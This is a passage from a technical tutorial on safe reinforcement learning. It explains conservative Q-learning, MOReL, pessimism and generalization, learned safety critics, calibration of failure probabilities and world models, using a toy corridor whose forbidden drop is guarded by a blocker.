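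A mask also prevents runaway value estimates, provided the update maximizes only over permitted actions. With a discount of 0.9, the values for going right from cells 1 and 2 then settle at their correct values of 29 and 30. But extending these two values in a straight line gives "right" in cell 3 a value of 31, compared with 30 for "stay", so the agent walks into the drop once somebody removes the mask.

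## Conservative value estimates: avoiding whatever is unfamiliar

Whether a corridor agent stays out of the drop can depend on accidents, such as a starting value or the slope of a line through the permitted rewards. A designer can remove this dependence by lowering the value estimate for every action the learner has no data on. Researchers developed these estimates, called *conservative* or *pessimistic*, for offline learning, but a blocked agent can also apply them to its own stored experience. It then avoids the forbidden region because its designer made it avoid everything unfamiliar.

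### Lowering the values of untried actions

The best-known method is conservative Q-learning. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-values to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the recorded data and $y$ is the usual Q-learning target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, computed from the previous estimates. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. The first term lowers the values of actions picked by a rule $\mu$. In the common version, $\mu$ is a softmax of the current Q-values, so the term lowers the action with the highest estimated value most. The second term raises the values of recorded actions, which offsets most of that reduction for them. The constant $\alpha$ sets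 the strength of both terms.

Suppose the agent in cell 3 of the corridor has gone left and stayed equally often. The discount is 0, the table credits only executed actions, and "right" starts at 5. With "left" at 2 and "stay" at 3, the softmax gives "right" 84% of the probability. The data contain no example of "right" in this cell, so only the downward term affects its value. As the value falls, its softmax share shrinks and the downward term weakens, but it never reverses. With $\alpha=1$, "left" and "stay" settle at about 2.25 and 2.75, while "right" keeps sinking below both. The agent therefore stays in cell 3, whatever starting value the programmer gave "right".

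The same loss works on a pit in the middle of a floor, where penalizing physically impossible actions would probably do little. It directly lowers the value of entering the pit from its edge, so it doesn't rely on a slope that starts far away. But the network must be flexible enough to fit rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for going right in the first three cells and then drop sharply in the fourth.

Kumar and colleagues prove two lower bounds, and they cover less than the name "conservative" suggests. One applies to the loss without its upward term. If $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability the estimate is at or below the true Q-value for every action in every recorded state. At a discount of 0 with unlimited data, the size of the reduction is easy to work out:

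$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\alpha\,\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)},$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is the fraction of recorded visits to $s$ in which the data show action $a$. With $\alpha=1$, an action that $\mu$ picks half the time loses 1 point if it makes up half the records and 50 points if it makes up 1%.

The other bound, for the full loss, guarantees only that the average value of the policy's actions in each recorded state is not too high. A single action may still be overrated, like "left" in the example, which is valued at 2.25 instead of 2. Kumar and colleagues prefer this weaker guarantee because it avoids making all the estimates needlessly low.

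Neither theorem covers the forbidden region. Both apply only to recorded states, and the derivation assumes that the data contain every action in each of those states. A blocker breaks that assumption by keeping the entry action out of the data. The formula then divides by zero, which matches the value in the table that falls without limit. The low value at the edge therefore follows from the loss but not from the theorems. Beyond the edge, the loss doesn't push values down at all, so if a gust of wind carries the agent across, its next choice again depends on extrapolation.

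In practice, the method made offline learning work on data on which earlier algorithms had failed. Trained on 1% of the recorded experience from the Atari game Q\*bert, it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the better of two earlier methods.

### One state for everything unknown

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) puts the pessimism into a model of the world instead. The algorithm first trains a model on the data to predict the next state. A detector then sorts state-action pairs into known ones, where the prediction is guaranteed to be accurate to within a set margin, and unknown ones. The agent plans in a modified decision process, where known pairs behave as the model predicts and any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step there.

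In the corridor, the only unknown pair the agent can reach is "right" in cell 3. In the theory, $\kappa$ is the largest possible size of a reward, which is 100 here. If the unknown action also earns $-\kappa$, then at a discount of 0.9 its value is $-100/(1-0.9)=-1{,}000$. The twin corridor, where cell 4 holds a prize, produces the same data and therefore the same modified world.

| At a discount of 0.9 | Corridor with the drop | Twin with the prize |
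|---|---|---|
| True value of "right" in cell 3 | −100 | 100 |
| Its value in the modified world | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Value of staying | 30 | 30 |
| Points lost by staying | 0 | 70 |

The agent stays out of both. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the modified world can exceed its true value only by an amount that depends on the model's errors, so a plan that looks good there is close to being that good in reality. They also bound the cost of the caution. Apart from errors that shrink with more data or better planning, the agent loses at most

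$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward size and $T$ is the time at which the best possible policy first takes an unknown action. In the corridor with the drop, the best policy never takes one, so $T$ is infinite and the loss is zero. In the twin, it does so as soon as it reaches cell 3. Starting there, the bound is 2,000 points, far above the actual loss of 70, but Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better than the bound allows.

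Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes the same divide in terms of data coverage. *All-policy coverage* requires the data to include whatever any policy might do, so a blocker rules it out by design. *Single-policy coverage* requires the data to include what just one policy might do, and that policy should be a good one. Under suitable assumptions about the function approximator, this is enough to learn offline from a manageable amount of data. The corridor's data cover the best policy if cell 4 is a drop, but not if it holds a prize.

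Sending unknown pairs to an absorbing state is pessimistic only if that state is worth less than the permitted alternatives, which is why HALT's low reward matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction in which an unknown pair ends the run and the agent receives 0 forever after. With the corridor's original rewards, that would keep the agent out, since staying is worth 30. But if the reward for every step is 5 points lower, staying in cell 3 is worth $-2/(1-0.9)=-20$, so the agent does better by ending the run.

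Kidambi and colleagues also trained agents in the learned model without pessimism. These agents did surprisingly well at first, often matching earlier offline methods. But in three of four simulated robots, their performance could collapse after a few hundred more rounds of training, which suggests that the policies had begun exploiting the model's errors. Learning was stable when HALT was included.

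### Recognizing the unfamiliar

An algorithm that counts visits in a table can identify an untried action by its count of zero. When states include camera images or continuous positions, almost every state is new in some detail, so the algorithm needs a rule for how much novelty to allow. MOReL's practical version trains four networks to predict the next state, each with different starting weights and data order. It treats a state-action pair as unknown when any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

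This test would probably miss the danger in the corridor. The networks predict the *change* in state, and in cells 0 to 2 "right" always adds one to the cell number. All four would probably predict the same change in cell 3, so the detector would classify the fatal action as known. Their prediction would be correct, because "right" does lead to cell 4. Only the reward there is unknown from the data, and the detector does not check rewards. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the algorithm already has the true reward function, which would reveal the drop. If the agent had to learn the reward as well, a straight-line fit would predict a reward of 4 in cell 4.

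The detector can also be too strict. Kidambi and colleagues note that it may mark a state-action pair as unknown because the data don't guarantee the model's accuracy there, even if the model is in fact accurate. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that disagreement within a group of networks often fails to separate a lack of data from randomness in the outcomes. An action the agent has tried thousands of times on a windy day may produce as much disagreement among the networks as one it has never tried.

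If a dataset is biased, collecting more of the same data may not help a pessimistic learner tell dangerous states from unfamiliar ones. For example, an operator decides each day whether to keep running a deteriorating machine or replace it. A cautious operator replaces machines early, so the records contain almost nothing about running an old one, however many years they cover. A pessimistic learner trained on these records would also replace machines early, whether old machines explode or run perfectly well. Its pessimism comes from the gap in the records, which is the same in both cases.

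### Safe behavior from wrong rewards

Pessimism can outweigh the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard robot datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards, then trained agents with five offline algorithms. In two of the tasks, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, a run ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps.

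The table gives the average number of steps the robots lasted. ATAC is an algorithm with provable pessimism, and CQL is conservative Q-learning. The "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a half-competent one.

| Dataset | Recorded runs | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, all zeros | ATAC, reversed | CQL, all zeros | CQL, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 22 | 79 | 714 | 959 | 42 | 6 |
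| Hopper, medium | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 998 | 595 | 962 |
| Walker2d, medium | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 105 | 322 |

An ATAC agent that lost points for hopping forward and staying upright still stayed upright for almost the whole run. It had learned from recordings in which the robot typically fell after 22 steps.

For the experiments with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded moments in which a robot fell, so the record of any run that ended in a fall stops just before it. A pessimistic learner gives the lowest values to whatever follows such a break, so it favors behavior that it can continue indefinitely without leaving the data, which for these robots means not falling. Copying the recorded actions does not have this effect, because a recorded action can lead to a state where the recordings stop. Agents that copied the medium Hopper data lasted only 541 steps.

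Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the labeled reward without ever leaving the data. They call the incentive to stay within the data a *survival instinct*. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward labels hardly matter. They also prove that if a dataset contains only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the data, the pessimistic learner visits only safe states with high probability.

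A reliable blocker produces data like this, with no recorded failures, and one comparison suggests that this helps. ATAC agents trained with the true reward on the random Hopper data lasted 79 steps when the falls were left in and 567 when they were deleted. Li and colleagues explain that a recorded fall adds a final state to the data, so an agent can stay within the data by falling. On the medium Hopper data, deleting the falls made little difference, and agents lasted 840 steps instead of 808.

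The effect depends heavily on the algorithm and the data. CQL with wrong rewards did much worse than the recorded behavior on the medium Walker2d data. In HalfCheetah, a running task, every recorded run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so staying within the data favors no particular behavior. Agents trained on that task with wrong rewards did at best about as well as the recorded behavior in most cases. In a separate safety benchmark, ATAC agents trained on data with every constraint-violating step removed were generally comparable to the best specialized safe algorithms. But in two tasks where a simulated robot moves in circles, their violation scores were 2.8 and 4.5, compared with 0.7 and 1.1 for the specialized algorithms.

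Although the agents learned from false rewards, Li and colleagues used the true rewards to choose each algorithm's degree of pessimism. For each algorithm, they ran trial agents at up to four settings and compared their true scores. An engineer whose robot must never fall could not tune it this way, because the robot might fall during a trial.

Insensitivity to reward also has a drawback. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct a bias in what the data cover. If a blocker has kept a robot out of a harmless corridor, a larger reward for going there may not change the robot's behavior.

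### When caution is uneven

Data coverage also determines where an agent is pessimistic, which affects how it behaves in settings missing from the training data. Many researchers recommend mild pessimism to improve generalization. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the structure of pessimism can matter more than its amount.

One paper proves two theorems about tasks with a symmetry, meaning that some change, such as turning the whole scene, leaves the value of every action unchanged. A network trains on a few versions of the scene and then has to act in others. The first theorem concerns very wide networks that learn pessimistic values with the correct symmetry. If the best action has a higher value than the rest by a sufficient margin in training, the network acts optimally in the new versions with high probability, however large the pessimism.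 The second theorem is that in some tasks, mildly pessimistic values without this symmetry are certain to lead to worse behavior than far more pessimistic values that have it.

In the example behind the second theorem, an agent stands somewhere on a circle. Action 1 gives 1 point and ends the run, while actions 2 and 3 do nothing. With a discount of 0.9, the true values of the three actions are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every position. The training data cover four positions a quarter turn apart. The pessimistic values are the true values with 1 subtracted for action 2, action 3, both or neither, depending on the position.

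| Position | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 45° (not in training) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |
| 90° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

On a plot of action 2's value against action 3's, the four training positions form the corners of a square. A network that respects the rotation connects them with a circle, which extends beyond the sides of the square. Halfway between two corners, its estimate for action 3 is therefore 1.11, above both that action's true value and the value of the best action. The agent keeps choosing action 3, stays where it is and never collects anything. Lowering the values unevenly created this overestimate between the training positions, even though no training value was too high. The theorem's guarantee holds only if the pessimism exceeds the network's possible error.

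The experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits on a circle and whose hand has to reach the center. The networks learned values at four shoulder positions, and the researchers tested them at 100 others. In the symmetric version, the researchers lowered the value of every action except the best one by the same amount. In the asymmetric version, the reduction for two of the nine actions varied with the shoulder position. The table gives average returns over 50 runs, where 1 is about the best possible.

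| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Increasing pessimism improved the results at new positions when the pessimism was symmetric and worsened them when it was asymmetric. The rows for 0.1 and 1 are the most informative because at 10 the asymmetric network already failed in training, so its poor result at new positions is not purely a failure to generalize.

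The experiment is better evidence than the theorems about very strong pessimism, because one step in the proofs assumes that a pessimistic value is never larger in absolute value than the true one. That assumption fails when, for example, the true value is 1 and the pessimistic value is −10. The symmetric version also had an advantage that missing data would not give it. The researchers lowered the value of every action except the one they had already identified as best, whereas real pessimism lowers the value of whichever actions the data covers poorly.

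A blocker can easily leave uneven gaps, for example by stopping a robot two meters from a ledge on the left but half a meter from an identical ledge on the right. The learner's caution will then differ between the two sides, which could make it too cautious or not cautious enough in a new room. Weltevrede and colleagues found that a designer who knows the symmetry can correct much of this unevenness by training the policy to respond identically to rotated copies of a scene. For one offline algorithm, trained on mixed-quality data from a single shoulder position, this raised the return at new positions from 0.34 to 0.96.

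### Caution that wears off

Pessimism suits an agent that stops learning before anybody removes the blocker. An agent that keeps learning afterwards can correct its low estimates by trying the actions. This would help in the twin corridor, where one step to the right reveals the prize, but the same step is fatal in the original corridor.

A greedy agent with a pessimistic table would not take that step, but one that still explores at random eventually would. A forbidden region is more insidious when its outer part is usually harmless. In the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, opening the valve at level 95 causes an overflow only if the inflow is strong and little water leaves. Most early attempts would earn the normal reward, so the estimate for opening the valve would rise and the agent would open it more often. In conservative Q-learning, the reduction shrinks as an action's share of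 the data grows, from 50 points at 1% to 1 point at 50% by the formula above. MOReL's detector, if retrained on the new data, would start to mark the outer states as known. The agent would lose its caution through near misses before it had seen an accident.

Caution can also fade without any such experience. If the designer drops the pessimistic terms from the loss once the agent is at work, so that the agent can improve faster, the low value for "right" would remain in a table, but further training on cells 0 to 2 could raise it in a network because no term in the loss keeps it low.

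How fast this would happen is hard to predict from the loss alone. The forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong is some reason for concern, although those agents had learned to avoid the forbidden zone from penalties rather than from pessimism. An engineer can reduce the risk by freezing the policy, or by keeping both the pessimistic terms and the old data in any later training.

### What excess caution costs

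The usual defense of pessimism is that unnecessary caution does little harm compared with an irreversible mistake. Pessimism also means the designer does not need to collect examples of harm. Li and colleagues mention medical systems, which would otherwise have to harm some patients before learning to avoid it.

As a rough calculation for the corridor, suppose a designer believes that cell 4 is the drop with probability $p$ and the prize otherwise. Entering is then worth $100(1-p)-100p=100-200p$ on average. At a discount of 0, staying is worth 3, so entering is better only if $p$ is below 48.5%. At 0.9, staying is worth 30 and the threshold falls to 35%. At 0.99, staying is worth 300, more than the prize, so the agent should stay out even if it is certain that the prize is there. An agent with a good, lasting source of reward has little to gain from an unknown region and much to lose. If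 the agent was too cautious, somebody can inspect cell 4 and let it in later.

The argument is weaker when the familiar region is also bad. If the agent lost 20 points for each step it stayed in cell 3, and moving back were no better, then staying would be worth −200 at a discount of 0.9. Even a certain fall, at −100, would be better, but an agent that values every unknown action at −1,000 would stay in cell 3.

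## Learned safety critics and the need for examples of failure

A pessimistic agent avoids whatever is unfamiliar, whether it is dangerous or rewarding. To make the agent avoid only danger, a designer can train a separate predictor, called a *safety critic*, to estimate the probability that an action leads to a catastrophe. A filter then rejects any action whose estimate is above a threshold. The filter is another blocker, but this one has to learn what to block, usually from examples of failure.

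### A record without failures

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic by an equation much like the one for Q-values:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. If the agent has already failed, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the expected value one step later, multiplied by a discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ that makes distant failures count less. The critic can be trained without a list of dangerous actions made in advance, as long as someone recognizes failures when they happen.

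Suppose the corridor agent has walked between cells 0 and 3 for a million steps behind its blocker. In every record, $I$ is 0. A critic that predicts zero risk everywhere satisfies the equation exactly, so its training error is zero, and more data from the same agent won't change that. Any other prediction for "right" in cell 3 would fit equally well, because the agent has never carried out that action. A tabular critic keeps its starting value for that action, while a network trained only on zero targets will probably predict a value close to zero.

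Attributing the outcome to the proposed action instead of the executed one makes the problem worse. The data then contain many cases in which "right" in cell 3 is followed by a safe state, so the critic learns that the action is harmless.

### One labeled fall

Now add a single record in which "right" in cell 3 leads to cell 4, with cell 4 marked as a failure. The critic's value for cell 4 is 1, so its value for the entry action is $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, which is 0.7 in the default settings of Srinivasan and colleagues. On later passes through the data, bootstrapping can carry the warning back one cell at a time. How far it gets depends on the policy that supplies $a'$:

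| Value of going "right" | Policy always goes right | Policy goes right or stays, half the time each | Policy never goes right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from cell 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| from cell 2 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0 |
| from cell 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0 |
| from cell 0 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, also a default, the first two critics would not let the agent leave cell 0, while the third would reject only the fatal step. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this problem. A critic that learns from a reckless early policy rates even cautious actions as dangerous, because reckless actions followed them. They therefore collect the critic's data with a policy whose actions the critic already filters.

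The discount also affects how far from a danger the critic predicts risk. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) mapped the predictions of critics trained for navigation tasks. A higher discount made the predicted risk rise earlier on the way to an obstacle, giving the agent more time to react. When the discount was too high, the predicted risk spread so widely that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

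One fall was enough in the corridor because the agent's ordinary experience had already connected the cells. An agent that is blocked from falling has plenty of this experience too, and lacks only the label that marks a fall as a failure.

### Failing while learning the task

Intrinsic fear, the remedy for forgetting mentioned earlier, gets its labels from the agent's own accidents. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates it on a game much like the corridor. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls to its death if it goes too far. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent soon learns to turn back near the top, but with more training it begins to walk uphill all the time and dies again. A large penalty for falling does not solve this, because the agent eventually discards the experiences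 that contained the penalty.

The remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state is within $k$ steps of a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last $k$ states in a memory of dangerous states that it never empties. It subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the Q-learning target, where $F$ is the predicted probability and $\lambda$ is a constant. On the hill, with $k=5$ and $\lambda=40$, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. A run there ends with a death, so no agent needed more than about 14 deaths.

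The choice of $k$ matters. In a task where the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, some fear models predicted danger only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a $k$ of 20 for this task. In three Atari games, they counted every lost life as a catastrophe, and the fear model raised the score in all three. It also reduced the number of deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agents died about as often as before, possibly because they were giving up lives to score points.

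The main guarantee is about reward, not safety. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate and the best policy is in a danger state with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then adding fear lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that limit is 0.4 out of a possible 1. The theorem does not limit how many catastrophes the agent needs before the fear model becomes accurate.

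In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) try to limit failures during training by using a critic that overestimates risk. The critic is trained with the loss from conservative Q-learning, but with the signs of the extra terms reversed. This raises the predicted risk of actions that the policy favors and lowers it for actions in the data. The researchers acknowledge that an agent still has to fail a few times if it learns purely online, with only a signal that marks failures.

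This critic could learn to reject the corridor's entry action, "right" in cell 3, without the agent ever falling. If the table credits executed actions, the data contain no examples of that action. As long as the policy still proposes it, the loss raises the action's estimated risk until it reaches the cap of 1. But this is again pessimism about an untried action, so the critic would also reject the step to the prize in the twin corridor.

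On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues plot the failures but don't give totals. Quite a few failures occurred even when they set the permitted probability of failure to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

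They also prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted probability, $\zeta$ the sampling error, $\Delta$ the amount by which the critic overestimates risk, and $\delta$ a limit on how much the policy may change in one update. The quantity $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy could raise the risk in the worst state, and it can be as large as 2. If $\epsilon_C = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the policy change adds about 2,800 to the bound. The overestimate $\Delta$ can subtract at most 200 if all risks lie between 0 and 1, so in this worst case the bound is far above 1 and places no limit on a probability. It becomes informative only when updates are very small or barely affect the risk.

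Another theorem limits the total number of failures. If the permitted probability of failure shrinks on a suitable schedule, the total grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, so training for 100 times as long would allow about 10 times as many failures.

### Failing beforehand

Srinivasan and colleagues move the failures to a pre-training phase, in a simulator or another setting where accidents are tolerable. The agent and critic first train together on an easier task. The agent then learns the real task while the critic filters its actions. Pre-training lasted between 50,000 and a million steps, and the paper plots the failure rates but doesn't give the total number of failures.

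In one task, the agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way around. While learning the real task, it fell in only 1% of the time. A four-legged robot that had pre-trained at 0.3 meters per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4. A robot without the critic fell about three times as often. In a third task, a robot hand dropped a cube less often with the critic than with any other method. But the critic was overly cautious, and the hand turned the cube less well than one trained without it.

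In theory, the filter keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold throughout the second phase. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that every safe state offers a safe action, and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets later. It also assumes that any action that can cause a failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes small risks. Srinivasan and colleagues did not require their experiments to meet these conditions. A perfect blocker during pre-training would keep the entry action out of the data, so the critic could not meet the coverage condition for that action. Srinivasan and colleagues leave open how to handle queries outside the training data.

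Thananjeyan and colleagues collected failures on purpose. In the navigation tasks, a simple program placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the tasks with blocks, it moved a gripper towards them and added noise so that they would sometimes topple. The critic learned from these recordings before the agent began its task:

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
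|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block out of a group | 20,000 | 363 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

Once the task began, a second policy, trained to reduce the predicted risk, took over whenever the critic rejected an action. The program used naive recording, which let the agent connect the actions it proposed with what followed. Without this connection, the agent rarely completed its task.

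The method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the real surgical robot. It has no formal guarantee. In the block-lifting task, performance dropped sharply without pre-training, but pre-training on 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as pre-training on 20,000. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the larger one, about 18 examples of them were enough.

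Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the critic had predicted the violations that still occurred. In the block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent them. On the surgical robot, the critic had flagged none of the collisions, even though it had trained on 649 steps with violations in the same workspace.

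### Keeping old failures in memory

The methods above date from 2018 to 2020. Newer systems still learn from failures, but they control more carefully which failures the critic trains on and for how long. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic and a filter alongside the task policy. To counter forgetting, it stores many old transitions, including unsafe ones and ones near the boundary, and continues to train the critic on them.

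The critic predicts the worst harm ahead instead of a probability. The designer supplies a function $h(s)$ that is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and the critic learns values that satisfy

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

A graded measure like this is much more informative than a label of 0 or 1. In the corridor, let $h$ be the cell number minus 3.5. Going right from cells 0, 1 and 2 then has values of −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5. A straight line through these values correctly predicts +0.5 for going right from cell 3, without the agent ever having to fall. But the designer had to know where the drop was to define $h$.

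The minimum in the equation selects the action with the lowest predicted harm, so it favors underestimates of harm, just as the maximum in Q-learning favors overestimates of reward. Zhang and colleagues train a backup policy to choose this action and occasionally let it act, so the data include the results of its choices. Without this step, the share of safe episodes in a simple braking task fell from 100% to an average of 83.87% over three training runs. The standard deviation was 28 points, which is consistent with two nearly perfect runs and one that failed about half the time. They did not test a smaller memory, so its contribution is unknown.

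Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to walk without entering areas set aside for people. With the learned filter, it stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 trials, compared with 80.37% for a policy without a filter, and earned 97% of that policy's return. It learned to fall away from the protected area when pushed hard. They do not report how many violations occurred during training, and they offer no formal guarantee for the learned filter.

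*Turning Safety into Competence* trains an adversary to drive the robot into failures instead of waiting for them to happen, running 2,048 simulations at once. Adding the resulting safety filter to one policy trained without it raised that policy's share of games without a safety violation from 69.1% to 91.5%. The paper's own policies, trained with the filter, still committed a violation in 10% of their games.

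### Interventions in place of failures

An agent behind a reliable blocker has no failures to learn from, but it has a record of the actions the blocker stopped. A program can mark each of these actions as a failure. In the corridor, "right" in cell 3 then gets a value of 1, and the effect spreads back to earlier cells as it would if the agent had fallen.

When training the critic, the program also has to treat each blocked attempt as the end of a run, even though the agent carries on. Otherwise the critic's estimate would add up repeated attempts. For a policy that proposes "right" at every step, the estimate would be $1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + \dots \approx 3.3$, which is too large to be a probability.

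At the edge of the forbidden region, a critic can learn from the blocker's interventions instead of from failures. But because it learns to predict when the blocker will intervene, it repeats the blocker's mistakes. It will rate a harmless action as dangerous if the blocker always stops it, and it learns nothing about dangers that the blocker misses. The Atari blocker of Saunders and colleagues, for example, missed danger at the top of the screen.

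Deeper inside the region, the critic has no labels. Suppose the corridor is longer, with an icy slope in cells 4 to 6 and the drop in cell 7. On the slope, an agent that tries to stay slides one cell to the right, and only "left" takes it back up. The blocker has stopped only "right" in cell 3. In every permitted cell "stay" was harmless, so a network that extends this pattern will rate it as harmless in cell 5, where it leads to the drop in two steps. Records of a few agents sliding down the slope would have corrected this error.

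The critic's mistaken predictions may also get closer to certainty the further the agent is from anything it has experienced. Thananjeyan and colleagues pass their network's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the ReLU layers before it continue in a straight line away from the data, the predicted risk approaches 0 or 1.

If the blocker is a program, engineers can run it on states the agent has never reached. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* does this with synthetic states. A human supervisor could also label some of these states, but only if someone shows or describes them. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest the reverse, with the critic alerting a human when it predicts a violation. They did not test this, and their surgical robot's critic would not have alerted anyone before the collisions.

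### What a predicted risk of 10% means

A filter with a fixed threshold needs accurate failure probabilities, not just a correct ranking of the actions. A predictor is *calibrated* if about one in ten of the actions it rates at 10% end in failure. Calibration is hard to achieve and to check when failures are rare.

One difficulty is that a useless critic can look excellent. If one recorded action in 10,000 leads straight to a failure, a critic that always predicts zero is right 99.99% of the time. Designers therefore often give failures extra weight in training, but this can distort the predictions. Lipton and colleagues train their fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. If $q$ is the true share of dangerous states, an output of $F$ from such a model corresponds to a real probability $p$ given by

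$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{F}{1-F}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, an output of 0.5 means a real probability of 0.1%, and an output of 0.99 means about 9%. This matters little for intrinsic fear, where the output only scales a penalty and the designer can adjust $\lambda$. But the uncorrected output would be badly misleading if a filter compared it to a threshold.

Thananjeyan and colleagues obtained extra failures by choosing dangerous starting positions. This makes risky situations more common in the data but does not change the chance of failure from a given state and action, so it harms calibration less.

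The discount distorts the values in the other direction, making them lower than the probability of failure. With the defaults of Srinivasan and colleagues, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a value of $0.7^7 = 0.08$, which is below the threshold of 0.1. The filter will reject the next step on that path, but this helps only if the agent can still escape. Small risks can also add up. A robot that falls with a probability of 1 in 21 at every step has a value of exactly 0.1, but its chance of falling within 30 steps is 77%. The robots in the experiments did much better than this, but a threshold of 0.1 does not guarantee that nine runs in ten are safe.

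Checking a small predicted risk takes many trials. If an action has caused no failure in $n$ independent attempts, its true failure probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Confirming a risk below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The blocker prevents even the first attempt at an entry action, so an engineer has to check the critic's estimate in a simulator or accept it untested.

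## What world models predict about places never visited

A *world model* predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action, whereas a safety critic only rates the action. An agent can therefore use a world model to work out the consequences of an action it has never taken. These predictions protect a blocked agent only if what the model learned in the permitted states also holds in the forbidden ones.

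Each recorded step supplies one training example. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\lVert \hat s(s,a)-s'\rVert^2+\big(\hat r(s,a)-r\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat s$ and $\hat r$ are the model's predictions of the next state and the reward, and $D$ is the recorded data. When the states are camera images, most models compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predict the next list instead of the next image. Feeding the predictions back in simulates many steps ahead. *SAFER* (2026) distinguishes two uses for such a model. An agent can train its policy on simulated experience, or it can plan as it goes, searching for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome.

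### Two predictions that both have to be right

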